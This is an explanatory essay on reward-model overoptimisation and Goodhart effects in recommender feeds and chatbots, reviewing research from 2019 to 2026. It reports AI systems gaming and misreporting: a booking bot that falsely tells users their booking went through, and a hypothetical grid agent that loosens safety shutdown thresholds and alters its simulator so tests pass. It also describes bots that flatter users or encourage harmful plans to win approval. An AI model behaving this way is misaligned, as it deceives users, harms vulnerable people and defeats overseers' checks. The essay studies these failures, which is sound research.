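"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. If, for example, longer answers were better in all the training pairs, the reward model would learn to reward length and keep rewarding it even after answers became tediously long. Simple noise would have slowed the rise in the gold score but not reversed it.

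Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's. The penalty for drift had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and did not improve the score at a given distance, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings.

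The gold model is a good stand-in for human approval but not for welfare. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can also differ from what people want, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. If people approve of flattery that is bad for them, the gold score could rise throughout training while their welfare falls.

### What later work found about the curve

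The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments of the answers as the gold standard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

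It is less clear whether more capable systems overoptimise more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists evidence on both sides. More capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward, getting a higher proxy score and a lower true score. But among chatbots trained directly on people's choices, one with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that training allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

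$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

Further optimisation can help until *K* reaches log *M*. Beyond that point, the data can't support any more gain, and optimising harder risks overoptimisation. Collecting more data raises this limit very slowly. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log *M*, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained at least 94% of the variation in the height of the peak. For the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. They also used a model in place of people. Their theory sets a limit on the height of the peak but doesn't predict how steeply the gold score falls afterwards.

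### Which proxies are hackable

If optimising a proxy too far can worsen results on the true goal, it would be useful to know which proxies are safe to optimise without limit. Under the strict definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a proxy is "hackable" if one policy (a complete way of behaving) can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal.

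"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If this proxy scores one plan higher than another, that plan leaves at least as many rooms clean.

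This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic every day, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten.

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True value (all rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Attic every day | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kitchen every day, attic on 90% of days | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A proxy is hackable if one policy can score higher on it than another while doing worse on the true goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any probability for each of its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true goal gives all policies the same score. Engagement is therefore hackable with respect to welfare, as is nearly every other measure a company might use.

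Skalse and colleagues add that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every disagreement between proxy and goal, including ones that training would never encounter and ones where excellent behaviour scores poorly on the proxy. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change on the way. The theorem rules out a guarantee of safety, but it gives no reason to think any particular feed does harm.

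*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to what most people worry about. It counts an optimised system as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than under a base policy. In its traffic example, software that controls cars is reward hacking if people's total commuting time is longer than with typical human drivers. Like Neth's Actual Balance condition, this definition depends on whether optimisation has left people worse off than before.

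### When the largest errors decide the result

Whether optimising a proxy ends in a gain or a loss depends partly on how often the proxy is wrong by a huge amount. A quantity is light-tailed if extreme values become rare very quickly, as with people's heights, and heavy-tailed if they stay fairly common, as with people's wealth.

Suppose that a chatbot's answers vary in value around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores nearly all of them perfectly. But one answer in 10,000, good or bad, triggers a glitch that adds a huge number to its score, and the glitches vary so much in size that the largest always wins. If any of the *n* answers contains a glitch, best-of-*n* sampling therefore picks an answer of average value. (The example is invented.)

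| Answers to choose from | Chance of at least one glitch | Expected value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 0 |

This is overoptimisation, even though the reward model is right 99.99% of the time and the value of an answer never competes with anything for resources. With enough answers to choose from, picking the highest score selects for the reward model's errors.

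Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both outcomes. If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty for drift can raise the true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can earn an enormous proxy score despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original. It can do this by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with a gigantic score, which greatly raises its average reward but hardly changes its KL divergence from the original. Capping the score of any single answer would prevent this.

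"Catastrophic" here means only that all the gains disappear. The system ends up worse than it started only if large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. If the glitches in the table affected only the worst answers, choosing from 100,000 would reliably pick one of those. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited when the size of the errors depends on the value of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which the goal falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster in this case when the errors have a lighter tail, so the outcome depends on which answers the large errors affect as well as how common they are.

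Kwa and colleagues checked two publicly available reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the models' errors are light-tailed too. They acknowledge that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value. Errors in engagement metrics may have heavier tails. Facebook's uncapped post scores looked heavy-tailed, though a high score is an error only if it overstates the post's true value.

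### Stopping before the fall

The true goal usually improves at first, so an obvious remedy is to stop optimising in time. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small simulated worlds, such as grids and mazes of random connections, to study when this is possible. They generated pairs of true and proxy rewards and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That share depends on the rewards and worlds they chose, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a real product will overoptimise.

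The fall in true reward can be explained geometrically. All possible policies can be pictured as points in a room with flat walls, where the proxy increases in one direction and the true reward in a slightly different one. Moving in the proxy's direction improves both at first. Once optimisation reaches a wall, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along the wall, which may lower the true reward.

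Sliding along a wall raises the proxy more slowly than walking across open floor, and the stopping rule uses this difference. If the designers know that the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they should stop when the proxy's gain per step falls below sin θ times its gain on open floor. For a θ of 30 degrees, that is half the open-floor gain. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents any fall in the true reward, and it prevented one in all their experiments.

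The rule loses reward because it guards against every true reward within the angle, including ones that would have kept rising. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, and the guarantee fails if the designers' estimate is too low.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimisation. Their argument seems right for new systems but is too strong for familiar ones, because Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for reward models of different sizes. Stopping early is most practical for a developer who has trained many similar systems and can check each one against real human judgements.

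### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Marklund and colleagues, who argue that very capable agents with fixed goals tend towards catastrophe, define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance.

An uninformed policy uses no information about the world or about what people want. A robot controlled by random numbers, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The best result such a policy can achieve is called the "contemporary value", because it represents life before the AI is deployed. A superintelligent robot that skilfully maximises an uninformed objective, such as a random function of its camera images, may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The "primordial value" is the best average result of optimising such an objective, and Marklund and colleagues assume that it is far lower than the contemporary value. A catastrophe is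 any result below a chosen threshold between the two.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the true goal that the proxy must contain to keep a near-perfect optimiser above the threshold:

$$I\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

*I* is the information in bits, $V^\dagger$ is the threshold, and $\bar V$ is the primordial value, with an allowance for its spread, $\bar\sigma$. *D* is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with these probabilities, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried.

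Dividing by *p* makes the requirement large. The objective has to identify roughly 1/*p* good outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be impossible and the agent would then need another.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the primordial figure, including the allowance, is 0.001, then *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If *p* is one in a billion, it needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so 4 billion bits would take at least 4 billion comparisons, about 13,000 times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities, so whether the requirement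 is manageable or hopeless depends on the values one assumes.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that allowing groups hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That may be true of the state of an entire company's software, but it seems wrong for many ordinary requests. A kind reply to a grieving person can take many forms, and at least one of them is almost always available, so *p* for the whole group is close to 1.

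Marklund and colleagues also explain why a proxy that is disastrous for a powerful agent can be useful to a weaker one, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose a penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. Under light pressure, the agent mostly chooses among behaviours that were harmless anyway, and even a little information about the true goal helps it choose well. They prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some level of pressure give a result above the contemporary value. The proof assumes that some uninformed policies turn out better than others, and it doesn't identify the right level of pressure for a given proxy.

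One example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. A weak agent might reduce outages by fixing ordinary bugs. A much more capable agent with the same objective could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

### How well the assumptions fit feeds and chatbots

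The catastrophe theorem assumes that the objective is fixed and depends only on outcomes, and that the agent pursues it almost perfectly. Feeds and chatbots fit these assumptions to different degrees.

Companies do change their objectives, as Facebook did with the angry reaction, and developers retrain reward models on new comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect such updates to help but leave the theory to future work. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score is β*d* log *k* higher than with a single round. Going from 50 rounds to 100 therefore helps only as much as going from one to two. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which nobody had tested when they wrote.

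Retraining corrects only some mistakes. New comparisons can teach a reward model that people dislike very long answers, but if people approve of flattery, the new data will reflect that too. Maier and colleagues add that recommendations change what users do, and therefore the data the next version learns from. A company can also adjust the details of an objective while keeping the same overall goal. Facebook, for example, adjusted many weights but still judged changes by their effect on "meaningful social interactions".

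The assumption about outcomes fits a feed fairly well, because clicks and watch time happen after the feed acts. It fits an ordinary chatbot less well, because a reward model usually scores the text of an answer, not what the user later does with it, and because the chatbot first learned to write by imitating people. Marklund and colleagues treat imitation as a case of judging actions directly, which their theorem does not cover, although they say their results do apply to objectives learned from human feedback. The assumption more closely fits an agent that works for days and earns its reward when the software passes its tests.

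Near-perfect optimisation is the least realistic assumption for a feed. A feed can act on the world only by ordering posts, and YouTube's experience with tabloid videos suggests that real rankings don't maximise even their own metric. Maier and colleagues explain why trained systems in general fall short: the model can't represent every strategy, the training data are limited, and training stops before it finds the best solution. They see this as a further danger, since a system that misses its objective may do something nobody intended. But it also means that we can't use a theorem about perfect optimisers to predict what such a system will do.

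Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, stop early and then release it with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model is not explicitly optimising anything while people use it. Their theorem would apply only if the model still behaved, as a result of its training, as though it were pursuing the objective, and they leave open when that happens.

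## Chatbots trained on users' approval, 2023 to 2026

Because a chatbot writes its own replies, rather than choosing among existing posts as a feed does, training can adjust every sentence towards whatever earns a higher score. Some developers now base that score partly on how long users keep talking or whether they press a thumbs-up button.

### Companion bots that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging. With best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and the user saw the one a reward model scored highest.

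The reward model learned from millions of past replies, and nobody had to label them by hand. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least two more messages. Suppose that a man writes at one in the morning that he can't stop thinking about a quarrel with his sister. The bot suggests that he get some sleep and ring her tomorrow, and he thanks it and logs off. He has sent only one more message, so the reply counts as a failure. If the bot had asked what else his sister had done to him over the years, and he had typed for an hour, the reply would have counted as a success. (The example is invented.)

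The method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In month-long tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, the best version raised the share still using the app on day 30 by 30% (for example, from 10% to 13%). These gains came from very light optimisation. Picking the best of four replies moves a chatbot a distance of only about 0.8 from the original, by the measure Gao and colleagues use. Picking from sixteen replies made conversations a further 14% longer, but the company stayed with four because sixteen cost more and took longer.

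Irvine and colleagues also compared reward models that predicted different things.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In Chai's test, the bot with the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly found, in the logs of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo, that users who had very long chats came back less often. That pattern could reflect differences between people who like long chats and people who don't. Chai assigned its bots to separate groups of new users, so its test is better evidence that a bot can lengthen people's conversations without doing as much to bring them back. The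 model of Kleinberg and colleagues would predict this result if some of the extra conversation came from impulse.

None of these metrics measures welfare. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves, which is probably true of many of them. The closest they came to asking users' opinions was a star rating, which the app requested for 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A short survey about loneliness at the start and end of the month would have revealed much more about users' welfare. With 10,000 people in each group, it could have detected a change of about 0.04 standard deviations if everyone had answered.

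### Learning which users reward a harmful reply

Users differ in what they approve of, and a chatbot can often distinguish between them from the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on feedback from users, a few of whom reward harmful replies.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely, and the researchers repeated it until approval stopped rising. In the four settings they tested, users talked through a personal problem as they might with a therapist, asked for help with a booking, asked whether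 to try something risky, or asked about politics.

When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy bot encouraged users to return to drugs. The booking bot's tool always failed, but users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the bot learned to get their approval by telling them that the booking had gone through.

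Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice and only a small share reward encouragement of their harmful plans. Background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. The result held when the notes didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

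Simple arithmetic shows why such a small share is enough. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Strategy | Approval from the 2 users who reward encouragement | Approval from the other 98 | Thumbs-up per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution for everyone | 20% | 90% | 88.6 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Encouragement for the 2 only | 100% | 90% | 90.2 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the score, but encouraging only the two raises it slightly. A company that looked at average approval would see an improvement, and a manager who read fifty random conversations would probably find nothing wrong.

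This is close to the reverse of the test for indifferent behaviour, which holds the proxy fixed and varies the effect on welfare. Here, going back to drugs is bad for both kinds of user, but only one kind approves of hearing that it's a good idea, and the bot's advice changed with that approval.

The remedies worked poorly. Adding conversations from standard safety datasets, even up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the bot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained bot scored the same on those tests as the original. The researchers also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the bot then no longer lied about the booking, but it learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really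 wanted to visit New York in this weather.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some were unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users who give such feedback would be enough. That follows from their results if a developer trains heavily on user feedback and the conversations reveal who belongs to the minority. The experiments can't show how large the minority is, or how the bot would behave if user feedback were one signal among several, which is how OpenAI uses it.

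### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with several reward signals. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like them. The company has to decide how much weight to give each one, much as Facebook's engineers did with likes and comments.

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

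OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not publish a comparison of the model trained with and without that data, so how much the data contributed is unknown.

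OpenAI's tests before release missed the new model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured it. In a trial, a small share of users tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone than flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the evaluation and trial results, and it launched the update because of what it called "positive signals" from people in the trial.

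The user trial was a weak check because it counted some of the same things as the training. OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice is good. Facebook had the same problem when it used "meaningful social interactions" both to rank posts and to judge the ranking.

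By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. People easily noticed the flattery and complained about it. If the update had instead made a few users slightly more isolated over six months, two days of monitoring would not have shown it.

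OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to what expert testers notice, and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. This is a stronger commitment than Facebook's management was willing to make in 2020, according to Anna Stepanov's memo. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised users more control over the chatbot's personality, which would help people who dislike flattery but might give more of it to people who like it.

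### Experiments on flattering advice

The April update was an extreme case, but ordinary chatbots also often agree with users. Cheng et al. (2026) put requests for personal advice to 11 models and found that they affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. That figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, because The Decoder reports that people affirmed the user 39% of the time and even the least sycophantic model did so 77% of the time.

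A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that the models are wrong, because people might be too harsh. The replies to harmful requests are harder to excuse, since the models endorsed deceitful or illegal conduct 47% of the time when users described it (Stanford, 2026).

Cheng et al. then had more than 2,400 people talk to chatbots, some of which were sycophantic. People who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic bot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they were keener to use the bot again. The Decoder reports that half of this group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who used a non-sycophantic bot. The experiments were randomised, so the sycophancy caused the difference. The other person in the conflict was also affected but could not rate the bot.

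Lee's Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes an experiment by Braeden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Their 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated what they thought, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating bot more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging bot felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers and explained their thinking in more depth. The default model had much the same effect as the validating one.

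The last result matters most here because it concerns a product as people actually encounter it. But people may have given longer answers only because they were defending themselves, and Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision. Each person had only one conversation, and a bot that seems irritating at first might earn more trust after a few months.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that followed people for longer. It assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

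| Outcome after three weeks | Neutral bot | Sycophantic bot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions (7-point scale) | 5.70 | 5.51 |
| How much more people felt understood by other people than by the bot | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The fall in social satisfaction is about a fifth of a standard deviation. People didn't spend less time with others, so the sycophantic bot seems to have changed only how they felt about their friends. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with the bot made people expect that being understood by a friend or relative would take more effort. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to measure social satisfaction but treated it as exploratory, so another study should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

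The evidence on whether sycophantic chatbots inflate users' opinions of themselves is mixed. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which sycophantic bots led people to rate themselves more highly. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind after three weeks. Participants in the experiments Hedrih describes also regarded the sycophantic bots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If this is common, asking users to rate a chatbot's fairness would reward the flattery it was meant to detect.

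All these experiments compare chatbots that researchers instructed to behave in different ways, so they measure how flattery affects people but not how much of the flattery in commercial chatbots comes from training on approval. Models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of polite agreement. The GPT-4o episode is better evidence about the effect of training on approval, though OpenAI changed several things at once.

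### Companions and loneliness

People who talk to companion bots were often lonely before they started, so comparing users with non-users can't show what effect the bots have. Researchers have run both surveys and experiments, and the survey results sound more alarming.

Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) describes a study of 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people design and talk to invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Heavier use at first seemed to go with higher well-being, but among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, intense use went with lower well-being, especially if they came for companionship. People more willing to disclose sensitive things to the bots also had lower well-being, although disclosure between people usually goes with feeling better.

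*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the study's preprint, describes a survey analysed with regressions. The data don't establish the order of events in Stanford's summary of the study, which says that isolated users "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". Someone having a breakdown may well talk to a bot more, and tell it more, because of the breakdown. The survey also shows how hard it is to find out what people use these services for. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason, but about half described their bots as a friend, companion or romantic partner.

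Studies that follow people over time help somewhat in separating cause from effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. It found that loneliness led people to chatbots and that using them for company preceded more loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, links sustained companionship with the bots to lower well-being through reduced contact with people. Its two surveys are harder to compare because the first let people choose only one reason for using the bots, while the second let them rate several. In both studies, another factor, such as a divorce, could have caused both the chatbot use and the later loneliness.

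Experiments on companion bots have had less worrying results, though not very encouraging ones. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a research review published on an app maker's website, reports that short sessions with a companion bot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. The relief may not last. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with nearly 300 first-year university students. Some texted a fellow student they had never met, others talked every day to a bot designed to be as supportive as possible, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The bot did no better than the journal, but it didn't make anyone measurably lonelier.

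Giving up a general-purpose assistant may make people slightly less lonely. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (a coefficient of −0.10), and the difference was still there two weeks after people had gone back. Those who took the longer break also met more people in person. Since 84% of participants mainly used AI for productivity, flattery is unlikely to be the main explanation. Participants said they had asked other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to the AI. Like the experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, this one measures the effect of a whole service, and a chatbot trained only for accuracy might replace a helpful colleague just as effectively.

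Some warnings about AI companions go further than the evidence. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but no proof of true psychological attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction. Findings can also depend on which part of welfare a study measures. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes research that linked companion use to better psychological well-being but worse social well-being.

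No published experiment has compared the well-being of people using a companion bot trained for engagement with that of people using the original version. Chai trained a bot for engagement and tested it against the original with users, but did not survey their well-being.

### What developers say they optimise

In its August 2025 statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said that it wasn't trying to hold people's attention, and that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It said it also looked at whether they returned each day, week or month, as a sign that the product was useful. Giving up time spent as a goal removes the reason to prolong conversations. But return visits are also a form of engagement, and Chai raised them by 30% without finding out whether its users were better off.

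Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, so that people come back because it does them good and not out of compulsion. When aims conflict, helpfulness generally comes after safety and ethics. Unlike a count of thumbs-up clicks, a document like this can make welfare part of the objective. But a person or another model must still judge which replies fit the document, and judgements based only on the conversation can't take into account what the user did next.

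Outside tests suggest that chatbots differ widely in how often they give in to a persistent user. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study in which users kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. The seven models affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, depending on the model. Developers can therefore largely prevent this behaviour, at least on questions with a known answer. A model that holds firm on those questions may still tell users what they want to hear on questions without one, such as whether to leave a husband.

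Lee describes a test closer to that kind of conversation. Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs to please the user cut the replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%, and adding a step in which the model checked its own answer brought the reduction to 77%. The researchers did not test this on patients. It is also unclear whether companies will make such an instruction the default, since users in Hall and Hart's experiment liked being challenged less.

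### Whether approval is a better proxy than clicks

Developers can fairly argue that approval is a better proxy than clicks, because people rate an answer after reading it but click on a video before watching it. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Chai's results also give some support, since avoiding replies that users rejected brought back more users than prolonging the conversation did. Approval can also reward accuracy and clear writing, which watch time barely reflects.

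Training on users' approval works best where users can check the answer. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within a minute whether it works. The users in the booking experiment couldn't see that the booking had failed, and people who ask whether they were right to shout at a colleague may never find out. Users in both cases rate the answer anyway, when they know least about its consequences.

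Agreement can also be good for people, and sometimes the user is right. A psychological expert quoted in TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* says validation can help people accept what they have been through, but becomes dangerous when it encourages risky behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues count any active affirmation as sycophancy, whether or not the user deserves it, so their experiments can't separate the effects of deserved and undeserved affirmation.

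Users also differ in whether they want to be flattered. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their bots without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic bot was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance, and these people tended to say that it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging bot tended to say that its advice was the most objective. If a developer trains a single model on the majority's choice, all users will get flattery. Personalising the model will limit flattery to the users who ask for it, but they may include the people it harms most.

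Asking for ratings later would help, because a user who lost her savings by following bad advice would probably not give it a thumbs-up a month afterwards. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction therefore addresses a weakness of immediate ratings. But it also brings back a problem that Carroll and colleagues found in simulated recommender systems, where training on long-term engagement created an incentive to change what users wanted. A chatbot could earn good ratings a month later by giving sound advice or by making the user more dependent on it. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but the result was inconclusive because training was too unstable at that length.

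## Whether training on a proxy gives a system indifferent motives, 2019 to 2026

A developer who trains a chatbot on users' approval knows what the training score rewards, but finding out what the finished chatbot pursues, if anything, is much harder. The score guides training but is not used to produce replies afterwards.

A ranking model like Facebook's, which only predicts clicks and comments, may have no representation of a reader's welfare, in which case it can't care about that welfare or disregard it. A language model, however, has learned from many descriptions of kindness, fraud and bereavement, and it can use that knowledge when it acts. In *ManagerBench*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) asked leading models how harmful various management decisions were, and the answers matched human judgements. So when a chatbot harms someone, it may not be because it failed to recognise the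 harm.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the goal a system was optimised for from any goal the system itself optimises for. People design bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap has no goal. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. Image classifiers generally don't do this, though a network that makes plans might. Hubinger and colleagues call the training score the "base objective" and the objective inside such a system, if there is one, the "mesa-objective".

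If θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside a model and π for a way of behaving, the relationship is

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Training adjusts the system's parameters to produce the behaviour that earns the highest score (left), while the system chooses its behaviour by its own objective (right). Training responds only to behaviour in situations that come up during training, and never compares the two objectives.

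An agent trained in mazes where every door is red, and rewarded for reaching a door, may learn to head for doors or for red things. Nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Similarly, a robot that has learned to pursue sweeping rather than a clean floor will clean well in training, but if it later finds a way to scatter the dust, it will do so and keep sweeping. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many more wrong goals than right ones usually fit the training data, and that some of the wrong ones are simpler.

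Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, which selects for spreading genes. People value food, company and much else for their own sake, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy won't bear close scrutiny, and use it to explain how a learned goal can differ from the training objective. But the analogy also counts against inferring indifferent motives from an indifferent objective, because people care about their friends' happiness even though natural selection doesn't select for that happiness itself.

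### Turner's argument about reward

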